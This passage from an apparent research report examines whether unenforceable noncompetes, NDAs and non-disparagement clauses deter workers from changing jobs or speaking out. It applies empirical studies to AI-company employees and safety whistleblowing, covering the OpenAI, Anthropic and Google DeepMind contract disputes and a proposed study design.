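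Courts that blue-pencil overbroad clauses remove much of the employer's remaining risk in using them. Sullivan argues that this practice takes away the main incentive to write a lawful clause, the danger of ending up with nothing. He says judges who focus on a fair result between the two parties in court overlook all the workers who have signed the same clause and will never challenge it.

Blue-pencilling can't be the whole explanation, because noncompetes are common even in California, where courts refuse to do it. *Understanding Noncompetition Agreements* (Prescott, Bishara and Starr, 2016) found that an employee in California appeared to be just as likely to have one as an employee in Florida. California employers must be getting some other benefit from the clause, or not thinking about it much.

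Some employers clearly know that the terms they use are unenforceable. Wilf-Townsend cites research showing that lawyers and insurers recommend such terms and point specifically to their psychological effect. Sullivan adds that an employer can make a clause seem more valid by suing occasionally and settling confidentially, so that other workers hear about the lawsuit but not how it ended. An employer might also use such a clause to screen out applicants who object to it, or include one it thinks is probably void in case a court disagrees or the law changes.

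Other employers are merely careless. Lawyers make mistakes, and companies keep using old forms after the law has changed. Sullivan cites a marina whose liability waiver was so broad that a federal appeals court struck it down, remarking that any competent lawyer could have written a valid one. A company with staff in many states may find it easier to use one contract everywhere than to check each state's law, which would help explain why noncompetes are as common in California as in Florida.

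Standard templates spread unenforceable terms further. Cowgill and colleagues note that templates for hiring independent contractors often include a noncompete. Wilf-Townsend describes a study of Boston-area leases in which 73% contained at least one unenforceable clause. Slightly over half of the leases were standard forms from commercial publishers or from associations of landlords or estate agents. A landlord who buys such a form may not know that part of it is void.

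Many employers also apply noncompetes as a blanket policy. Starr's brief for the Economic Innovation Group cites a 2022 government survey of 446 private companies. Among those that used noncompetes and had hourly workers, 55% imposed them on every hourly worker. This looks more like routine hiring paperwork than a judgment about who knows valuable secrets, although a company that wanted to discourage everyone from leaving would also impose them on everyone.

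Employers send more reminders about noncompetes when the clauses are unenforceable. Copied forms and blanket policies can explain how a void clause gets into a contract, but not why reminders are more common in these cases. A manager who sends one may sincerely believe the clause is valid, but if that were the usual reason, reminders should be about equally common whether or not the state enforces noncompetes. The difference suggests that at least some employers use reminders because they know they can't rely on a court.

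## Does the finding carry over from changing jobs to speaking out?

An engineer who doesn't call a regulator because of an NDA is making a different kind of choice from one who turns down a competitor's offer because of a void noncompete. Researchers have found silence much harder to study than job changes, because state law on NDAs hardly changed until 2019. Studies of what happened after the law began to change suggest that NDAs do keep people quiet. But these studies cover ordinary workplaces, and disclosing a danger differs from changing jobs in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

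### What happened when three states narrowed NDAs

The #MeToo movement showed that employers had used NDAs to hide sexual harassment. In response, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using employment contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The laws did not change trade secret protections.

| State | In force from | What contracts could no longer forbid | Applies to older contracts? |
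|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2019 | Disclosing any unlawful act in the workplace | Yes |
| New Jersey | March 2019 | Revealing details of discrimination, retaliation or harassment claims | No |
| Illinois | January 2020 | Truthful statements about alleged unlawful employment practices, if the employer imposed the term as a condition of the job | No |

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) used these laws to test whether NDAs suppress criticism. They relied mainly on about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021 on Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars.

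The three states passed other workplace laws at around the same time, including limits on forced arbitration. To separate out the effect of the NDA laws, the researchers compared industries as well as states. They used data from the salary website Payscale on the share of workers in each industry who had an NDA, which ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs had been holding back criticism, ratings should have fallen furthest in the industries that used them most, and only in the states that changed the law. Economists call this a triple-difference design.

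Ratings did fall in that pattern. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of an industry's workers with an NDA, the average rating fell by a further 0.027 stars. The difference between construction and professional services was therefore about 0.08 stars. The researchers multiplied the effect by the average share of workers with an NDA, about 60%, to get an overall fall of 0.16 stars, or nearly 5% of the average rating. This overall estimate goes beyond the data, since no industry was free of NDAs. In the version published in 2026, the fall is about 6%, mostly among firms that already had low ratings, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

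The reviews also became more negative. In the 2022 version, one-star ratings became 16% more common and five-star ratings 14.5% less common. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "cons" and no more under "pros". Words related to harassment appeared 22% more often, although fewer than 2% of reviews had contained them before.

Glassdoor reviewers can leave out their job title, which makes them harder to identify. Among reviewers who gave three stars or fewer, the share who left it out fell by nearly a quarter, from a base of about 16%. This result looks the most like a weakening chilling effect, because workers who had only become angrier with their employers would have had no obvious reason to reveal more about themselves.

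The evidence is weaker than some of the paper's significance tests suggest. When the researchers assigned the laws to randomly chosen states 500 times, 5% of these random assignments produced a fall at least as large as the real one. California and Illinois each showed a clear effect, but New Jersey, which had the narrowest law, did not. The researchers could not tell when any wrongdoing took place or whether employers had rewritten their contracts.

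Glassdoor reviews are a weak stand-in for safety disclosures. Writing one takes a few minutes, and the reviewer gets access to other people's reviews in return. Reviewers face some legal risk, since employers have sued Glassdoor more than 100 times to unmask them, but most of those suits failed. Ratings also fell for categories such as career opportunities, which have little to do with unlawful conduct. Perhaps workers took the laws as general permission to speak, or perhaps unhappy reviewers give low ratings in every category.

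The study also differs slightly from the noncompete experiments because it measures what happens when the law narrows a term, not how many people go on obeying the term afterwards. Workers' behavior changed, so the law or the publicity around it must have mattered, as it did when Oregon and Hawaii restricted noncompetes. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect to news coverage of NDAs. California is the most interesting case because its law applied to contracts that people had already signed. Criticism increased there even though the wording of many workers' contracts stayed the same. Other workers may have stayed silent because they never heard about the change, and the study cannot count them.

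Complaints to government agencies bear more directly on whether unenforceable terms discourage speaking out. Even before these laws, an NDA generally could not stop a worker from complaining to a federal agency, so any silence towards those agencies was probably a response to an unenforceable term. Sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% in the three states. But the figures don't show the industry, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the NDA laws from that of the other #MeToo laws. They also estimated a 43% rise in complaint-driven inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain.

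### Reports to journalists and safety inspectors

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) used the same laws in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* to study disclosures with higher stakes than an online review. They counted business-press articles about companies headquartered in California, New Jersey and Illinois. After the laws, these companies received more coverage than companies elsewhere. The extra articles were mostly negative and dealt with legal trouble, crime and social responsibility, while coverage of earnings and other financial matters didn't change. Articles that cited employees or anonymous sources also became more common.

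That pattern fits laws that freed people to talk about misconduct but not about trade secrets. But the comparison is weaker than the one in the Glassdoor study because it doesn't contrast industries with many NDAs and industries with few, and it has only one year of data from before the first law.

The increase came from companies with large workforces, where a leak is harder to trace. This is discouraging for AI safety, because perhaps a dozen people know the result of a given internal test. The company could often work out who had disclosed it, whether or not the NDA was enforceable.

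The nearest parallel to an AI safety report is a warning to a regulator about physical danger. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted significantly more OSHA inspections in states that restricted NDAs. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If both results hold up, inspections probably rose because people reported more of the problems that existed, not because workplaces had become more dangerous.

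Starr co-authored both the Glassdoor study and most of the noncompete research, so it is useful that three other teams have found compatible results. The studies are not fully independent tests, though, because anything else that changed in the same states at the same time could have skewed all of the results.

### What AI employees say about their contracts

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes replies to an anonymous survey by OAISIS/Third Opinion, an organisation that one of the co-authors represents. One AI employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company".

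If that employee had evidence of a suspected crime, the belief was probably wrong, because federal law gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence. The employee may have been right to worry if the concern was about something dangerous but legal. Another respondent thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might be the best way to handle an urgent concern. The federal immunity doesn't cover tips to the press, so someone who avoids regulators for fear of an NDA could end up taking the legally riskier route.

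These few quotations were chosen for a paper that argues for a federal whistleblower law, and they can't show how common such beliefs are. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign statement, similarly reports that many current and former staff of leading AI companies said in its interviews that they did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asks companies, but not their employees, what those systems cover, including whether staff can raise credible safety concerns that don't involve a breach of a specific policy.

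A Movchan Agency survey, described in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

This is a commercial survey, and the 82% covers much more than safety. It also concerns conversations inside the company, which an NDA does not normally restrict, so most of the silence it describes would exist without NDAs. The answers about equity are more relevant, because an employee who fears losing shares for speaking in a meeting is unlikely to feel safer calling a regulator.

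### Is it harder to speak out than to change jobs?

People who ignore a noncompete get a job in return. The recruiters in the field experiment had to give up paid work to comply, and many complied anyway. An employee who complies with an NDA usually gives up nothing, because most of the benefit of a disclosure goes to the public while the employee takes the risk. Much less fear should therefore be enough to keep someone quiet than to make them turn down work.

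*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and finds that whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43–57% of them. The figures cover only people who spoke out, so they leave out anyone who stayed silent out of fear. Whistleblowers also have less support than people who change jobs, because a competitor has an interest in reassuring someone it wants to hire, while only a few nonprofits and lawyers have a similar interest in reassuring a whistleblower.

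Other differences suggest that unenforceable terms may discourage speaking out less than they discourage changing jobs. A former employer will eventually find out that someone has joined a competitor, but it may never learn who sent an anonymous tip. However, only 13% of the whistleblowers in those 30 cases reported anonymously, so this protection is limited in practice. The moral pressure to keep a promise may also be weaker. In the experiments on breach of contract described earlier, people objected when one side profited from breaking a deal. A whistleblower seldom profits and may feel a stronger duty to the people at risk.

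AI researchers can also take more risks than freelance recruiters, because many are rich, could find another job quickly and can pay for legal advice. Some are already willing to be seen as critics. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). But supporting a policy reveals no secrets, so it doesn't show that these employees would ignore an NDA. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have asked the company to release them from their NDAs so that they can discuss AI risks. Their request suggests that they take the agreements seriously.

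Much of this wealth is also in shares that the employer can affect. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk when he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement in 2024. Current staff could also lose future pay. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at will, and they could then miss out on lucrative payouts.

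So an employee's wealth matters less than how much of it they have already cashed out. A former researcher who has sold their shares and hired a lawyer is probably harder to deter than a recruiter with a noncompete, and a current employee with most of their savings in unsold shares is probably easier.

### Some of the caution is justified

The finding that most workers in states like California wrongly think noncompetes are enforceable doesn't fully apply to NDAs. NDAs are usually valid in part, so an engineer who worries about breaking one is often right to.

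Courts have been more willing to enforce NDAs than other common restrictions on employees, according to Sockin and colleagues. Employers also write NDAs very broadly. Holstead and colleagues cite a study by Hrdy and Seaman of employment contracts that came to light in federal trade-secret lawsuits. Of these contracts, 77% explicitly covered trade secrets, and 97% covered anything the employer considered confidential. Forty percent made no exception even for public information or the employee's general skills, and almost all lasted indefinitely. Contracts that end up in litigation may not be typical, but an engineer reading one of these would find very little in it to show which parts are enforceable.

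If the engineer with the cyberattack test results decided against reporting suspected fraud to an official, someone could confidently blame an unenforceable term. They couldn't be confident of that if the engineer decided against giving a newspaper the full technical details, or against warning a regulator about a model that is dangerous but breaks no law.

The same uncertainty can discourage conversations that the company wants. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may fear breaching their confidentiality agreements when they talk to outside reviewers, and recommends that managers explain what the agreements cover. A company that has invited reviewers can remove this fear by giving employees brief written permission to talk to them.

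### How a study could measure the effect

No study measures how many safety disclosures AI employees withhold because of unenforceable terms. The nonprofit AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey of staff at six leading AI companies, which asks about barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. It could show how common certain beliefs are, but it would struggle to show whether NDAs keep people silent. If nearly everyone at these companies has an NDA, there will be no comparison group, and people can't always explain well why they stayed silent.

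An experiment could get around this with invented cases. Independent lawyers would first sort a set of possible disclosures into those that a court would allow a company to forbid and those that it would not. Researchers would then show AI employees some of these cases and ask what they would do. They would vary three details at random:

- whether the contract has no NDA, a broad NDA, or an NDA with a clear carve-out for reports to the government
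- whether the report would go to a regulator or a journalist
- whether the company can block the employee from selling shares

Suppose that 60% of employees would take a legally protected concern to a regulator if they had no NDA, and 40% would do so with a broad one. The 20-percentage-point gap would be the effect of an unenforceable term. A similar gap for disclosures the company may lawfully forbid would just mean the NDA was working as intended. If the gap for protected reports grew when the company controlled the share sale, fear of an out-of-court sanction would partly explain the increase.

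People may not do what they say they would do, so the next step would be to observe behaviour. A company could send a randomly chosen half of its staff a letter confirming that their NDAs don't restrict reports that the law already protects. The letter would give nobody new rights, so if the people who received it made more reports than the other staff, the others were probably holding back because they misunderstood the contract or feared how the company would use it. The researchers would need an independent body to count the reports without telling the company who had made them.

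The main difficulty is that reports are rare. If 2% of employees would report within a year after getting the letter, and 1% without it, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several companies would probably have to take part. Researchers would need fewer people if they counted something more common, such as requests for confidential legal advice. If those rates were 10% and 5%, about 435 people in each group would be enough.

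Companies may not want to help. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. Researchers can run the experiment with invented cases without a company's permission, but the people they recruit may worry that even answering the questions breaches their NDA.

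## What have AI companies' agreements said, and how did staff respond?

Most of what outsiders know about AI staff and their contracts comes from three public disputes over non-disparagement clauses, at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and at Google DeepMind in late 2026. The disputes differed in when people signed the clause, what they stood to lose by criticizing the company, and how the company backed down.

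### OpenAI's exit papers

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, described an agreement that OpenAI had been giving to departing staff. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes such a penalty as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

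The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more effective. People who had signed couldn't warn colleagues who were about to receive the same agreement, or tell a journalist why they had no comment. Outsiders couldn't tell a contented former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet.

The threat to equity worked in two steps. OpenAI's separation letter required anyone with vested equity to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days to keep it. Employers often ask departing employees for such a release, but the one OpenAI then supplied also contained the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. An employee who read only the letter would not have expected to give up the right to criticise the company.

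In principle, a departing employee could have asked a lawyer to write a release without a promise not to criticize the company, and sent that to OpenAI within the 60 days, but this would have required legal advice at short notice. In a second article on 22 May, Piper reported two cases in which OpenAI's offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, the company said it needed the signature within seven days.

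Piper also described a former employee who hired a lawyer and turned down the first version of the agreement. OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and warned instead that it could keep him from selling it. The two threats may differ little in practice for someone who holds shares in a private company. The change also meant that a lawyer's opinion on whether OpenAI could lawfully cancel the equity no longer settled the matter.

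OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the day after the first article. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He added that the provision should never have been in any document and that he hadn't known about it but should have.

The documents in Piper's second article made that last point harder to accept. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and its head of people had signed the separation letter containing the 60-day condition. The founding papers of the company that held the staff's equity gave OpenAI broad power to take back the equity or block its sale. Altman had signed those papers in April 2023, though he may not have read them closely. In a message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that the team had noticed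 it about a month earlier.

Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back any equity is weak evidence of whether the threat worked. OpenAI would have taken back no equity if every departing employee had obeyed the clause, or if they had all ignored it and the company had done nothing. In the field experiment with recruiters, the first firm's noncompete kept many recruiters from taking paid work even though the firm never sued anyone.

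### Who signed, who refused, and what they said afterwards

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance research, left in April 2024 without signing. He explained on the online forum LessWrong that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He also noted that he was not completely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

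His case shows that even a very large penalty doesn't stop everyone. It is much weaker evidence about typical employees, because someone who plans to criticise the company has the strongest reason to refuse. He also acted before anyone outside knew about the terms, so he had no public support and no reason to expect OpenAI to back down. OpenAI eventually said that he and everyone else would keep their equity.

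Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year before Kokotajlo, did sign. He later wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". OpenAI had offered him nothing else in return. Because he had left on good terms, he inferred that the company had given the agreement to nearly everyone who left.

After Piper made the agreement public, Hilton would have revealed little by confirming that he had signed one. He still waited a week, until the day after OpenAI released him from it. The delay fits the idea that the secrecy clause, or the threat to his equity, was keeping him quiet, though he might just have wanted to see how the company would respond.

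But Hilton added that when he signed, he had no intention of criticising OpenAI. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how much criticism the clause prevented. Many people who sign such a promise would not have criticised the company anyway. Others may find a reason to speak only years later, when they remember signing an agreement but not its details.

OpenAI began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement terms on 23 May 2024, six days after the first article. It told them that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also said it would not enforce those terms or the bans on soliciting its staff. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

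OpenAI's release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. A company has a reason to treat these differently, because both sides gave something up and the former employee may want the protection. But senior staff and people who left after a dispute are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual agreement, and they may also have the most to disclose. OpenAI did not publish how many mutual agreements it had.

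The release also left OpenAI in control of share sales. Hilton warned that the company could still prevent people from selling, which could make their equity worthless for an unknown period. OpenAI had said it did not expect to change its practice of letting former employees sell. Hilton believed the company meant it, but thought many people would remain afraid because OpenAI had already used access to sales as a threat. He asked for a legally enforceable promise of equal access. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its policy to let current and former staff sell shares on the same terms.

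Some criticism came before the release. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in mid-May and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He had left only days earlier and may not have signed any exit papers yet. Within weeks of the release, several former employees were criticising OpenAI under their own names. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to restructure.

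The release did not necessarily cause this criticism. Piper's articles and the departures of well-known researchers came at the same time, and either could have encouraged people to speak. The press was also more interested in what they had to say. There is no comparison group of former OpenAI employees who read the same news but remained bound by the terms. The best evidence that the terms affected behaviour is still the testimony of people like Hilton, who explained why they had signed.

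In late May 2024, two LessWrong users tried to work out which former OpenAI employees were still bound by agreements not to criticise the company. They listed hundreds of former employees and asked them to confirm that they were free to criticise it. Only a handful had publicly done so at that point. Because the contracts were secret, it was hard to tell whether the others were bound or just had no interest in answering.

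### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements, which they said prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

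They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish critics through their vested equity.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Staff could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

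OpenAI's release had already met much of the first request. The fourth would go furthest, because it would cover some disclosures that an NDA can lawfully forbid. A company that accepted it would have to trust staff to judge when other channels had failed. The signatories agreed that employees should not release confidential information needlessly. They argued that a company should first create an adequate anonymous process, and that once it existed, staff should normally use it before going public.

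The signatures are also evidence of how staff behaved. Seven people signed by name and six signed anonymously. Five of the seven had left OpenAI, and another had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at one of the companies. The four signatories still working at OpenAI were all anonymous.

The four current OpenAI employees can't have withheld their names because of the company's exit agreement, since they hadn't left. They may have feared dismissal, the loss of future equity or trouble with colleagues. Two former OpenAI employees also remained anonymous, less than two weeks after the company had started releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms. They might have had mutual agreements that were still in force, but they might equally have doubted the company's assurances or wanted to protect their careers.

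Thirteen people are too few to support a general conclusion, and they chose to take part. Still, the pattern suggests that withdrawing a non-disparagement clause mainly helps people who have already left, because current staff have other reasons to hide their names.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investor fraud, that OpenAI's agreements unlawfully discouraged reports to the government. The Washington Post published details on 13 July, based on a seven-page letter the whistleblowers had sent to the SEC's chair.

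They made four main allegations. The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The agreements also made staff waive the financial awards that the government pays successful whistleblowers. Finally, OpenAI required staff to keep the agreements themselves confidential.

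If the allegation about consent was accurate, an employee with evidence of fraud would have had to tell the company before telling the government. That could deter someone who did not want to criticise OpenAI publicly. Giving up the award matters because an AI employee who reports wrongdoing may lose a very well-paid career, and an award is one of the few things that could make up for that loss.

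OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. It did not directly answer the allegation about consent, because a policy can protect a right that a separate agreement appears to take away, and employees would still have to decide which document to trust.

The complaint contains only allegations. The whistleblowers came forward despite any fear the agreements caused, so their conduct can't show that the terms kept anyone from the SEC, and employees who read the consent requirement and gave up would have left no record. The whistleblowers did remain anonymous, though, and they acted only after Piper's articles had exposed the exit papers.

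On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote that in May OpenAI had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. Cancelling these terms should reassure staff more than a promise not to use them, because managers could later change their minds about a promise.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had also used non-disparagement clauses. This became public at the end of June 2024, when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident from private information that the company had asked people to sign such clauses and keep them secret. He could not share his evidence.

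Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered on the same forum within days. He wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had since decided that even this use conflicted with its mission, and had begun removing the terms on 1 June.

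McCandlish also told people who had signed that they were free to say they had, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company. Readers immediately asked whether it would still enforce the clause against other criticism. This matters because an employee can't always separate safety concerns from other criticism. For example, someone who thinks managers ignored a safety team might need to describe how those managers treat people generally.

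Severance is new money, unlike the already earned pay at stake in OpenAI's agreements. An employee who takes severance has accepted money not to criticise the company, perhaps quite willingly, and may feel more obliged to keep the agreement.

The episode is weak evidence that the clauses kept people silent. Nobody has published the number of people who signed or shown that any of them wanted to criticise Anthropic but didn't because of the clauses. But the clauses stayed out of public view for years, and Anthropic confirmed them only after an outsider raised the matter. Anthropic started its review two weeks after Piper's first article, which suggests the reporting on OpenAI led other companies to look at their own forms.

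### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 and publicly criticised Google's military contracts, although she had signed a promise never to disparage the company. She told the BBC that she was, in principle, barred for life from criticising Google but had decided to disregard this, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

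She objected mainly to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel, and to an April 2026 agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. She had first tried to change the company from inside. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting, and that more than 600 employees signed a petition against the Pentagon deal without success. News articles she shared on internal channels were deleted if they contained the word "genocide", for violating a policy on aggressive language.

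Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Breese notes that Google's parent company has a market value of around $3.5 trillion. Employees who have resigned can no longer be fired, so a lawsuit becomes the more important threat.

Liguori spoke anyway. In an interview with Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she encouraged others to do the same and distinguished between people's perception of the boundaries and "the real boundaries". This is close to the difference between what a contract appears to forbid and what a company can enforce. She gave the interview days before news emerged that Google would not apply the clause to people who had left, so she can't have been relying on that assurance.

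Liguori spoke out even though the clause worried her, but her case doesn't show how many others stayed quiet. She was also unusually determined. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people. Someone with a less certain concern, such as a worrying but ambiguous test result, might not take the same risk.

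Her criticism also differed from a typical safety disclosure because both contracts were already public and she had worked on power grids rather than on either deal. An engineer who wants to reveal an unpublished test result also has to worry about the confidentiality agreement, which is more likely to be enforceable.

After Liguori spoke out, colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar lifetime clauses. The clause can't have stopped those who hadn't known about it from criticizing the company. They resemble the recruiters in the field experiment who skipped page seven and learned about the noncompete only from the firm's reminder. The publicity around Liguori may have discouraged some of them by showing them what they had signed, and encouraged others by showing them that a former colleague had broken the promise without being sued.

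The Washington Post reported on the dispute on 3 November 2026. According to International Business Times, the Post had examined one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The two described an internal discussion among dozens of people. Wilkins writes that some openly criticised the clause and compared it to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*.

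One of the employees told the Post that if the clause was not enforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". That is an opinion about Google's motive, but whatever the motive, the clause can deter employees who think the company might act on it.

Two interviews can't establish how widespread that view is, and Google has not disclosed how many people are bound. Both employees wanted anonymity, but that proves little about the lifetime term because they still worked at Google, which could discipline or dismiss them for talking to a reporter even if their contracts let them speak freely after leaving.

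A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. A spokesperson also confirmed that Google had recently rewritten the contract for new hires so that the ban ends when their employment does. Existing contracts did not change, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Radar Digital reports that Google removed only the part covering the time after employment, so new hires apparently still can't criticise the company while they work there.

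Employees want Google to remove the wording from the old contracts as well. They argue that an executive's assurance leaves them unsure whether they can speak. This is reasonable because executives leave and companies change their policies. A critic who receives a legal threat in ten years would be better off with a signed release than with a newspaper's account of a staff meeting.

Google could waive the clause with one letter, as OpenAI did in 2024, without amending many individual contracts. It might say that its assurance not to use the clause already gives staff what they need, but keeping the clause has somewhat strained its relations with them. Its lawyers may want to keep the option for an extreme case, or perhaps nobody has got round to changing it. A cautious employee has some reason to think Google might use the clause.

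| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the clause appeared | Exit agreement | Severance agreements and some contracts outside the US | Employment contracts of many London staff |
| What staff feared besides a lawsuit | Losing vested equity or being unable to sell it | No threat to vested equity, according to the company | Retaliation, among current staff |
| How the company backed down | Letters to former staff | Public statement by a co-founder | Executive's statement to UK staff |
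| What the first announcement left in place | Mutual agreements | Possibly, bans on criticism unrelated to safety | The wording of existing contracts |

Each company acted only after the clause, or a competitor's similar one, became public. None announced that it had sued a former employee for disparagement. The terms could therefore have discouraged criticism for years, with almost no harm to the companies until reporters and staff began to discuss them.

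Employees have continued to resign publicly from AI companies. The A.V. Club reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in 2026 over how those companies were handling AI, and International Business Times UK reports that two researchers left Google DeepMind in October alone over its military work. Comparing the number of public departures at each company would not isolate the effect of the contracts or show that the releases of 2024 led to the criticism at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies differ in size, in what their staff object to and in how much attention a resignation gets.

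### What the companies' reporting policies promise

After the disputes of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic published commitments about how staff can raise concerns. OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It lets employees take concerns to managers, the legal and personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline, and it forbids retaliation. It also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. An employee who feared that the older agreements required the company's consent for such reports could cite the policy as evidence that OpenAI no longer took that position.

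In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offered an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause would not cover safety concerns, and the person could reveal that the clause existed. Staff could also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it.

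Anthropic's promise to let people reveal the clause addresses one of the worst features of OpenAI's old agreement. If former employees can say that they have signed, journalists know how to interpret their silence and colleagues know what to expect when they leave. The promise also covers candidates and current employees, including people who have never seen a severance agreement.

Google points to its internal channels for concerns about safety and responsibility, and a spokesperson told the Post that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue" about these subjects. Liguori's experience shows the weakness of relying on internal discussion alone. She asked for a team discussion and was refused. She also shared articles on internal channels and joined a petition, and she left when none of this changed the company's decision. Her complaint was about a business choice that executives had made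 knowingly, and a reporting channel is better suited to problems that executives don't know about or would want to fix.

Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's 2024 commitment gives staff general permission to take confidential information to the press, so the two documents leave the fourth request in the "right to warn" letter largely unmet. The companies have a fair reason for caution, since an employee could misjudge a risk and publish something dangerous. But the documents offer little help to an employee who has tried every internal channel without success and whose concern involves no breach of the law.

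California's SB 53 now requires part of this. Large AI developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it. Employees in other roles have to rely on whatever channel the company chooses to offer.

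## Which of these terms would a court refuse to enforce?

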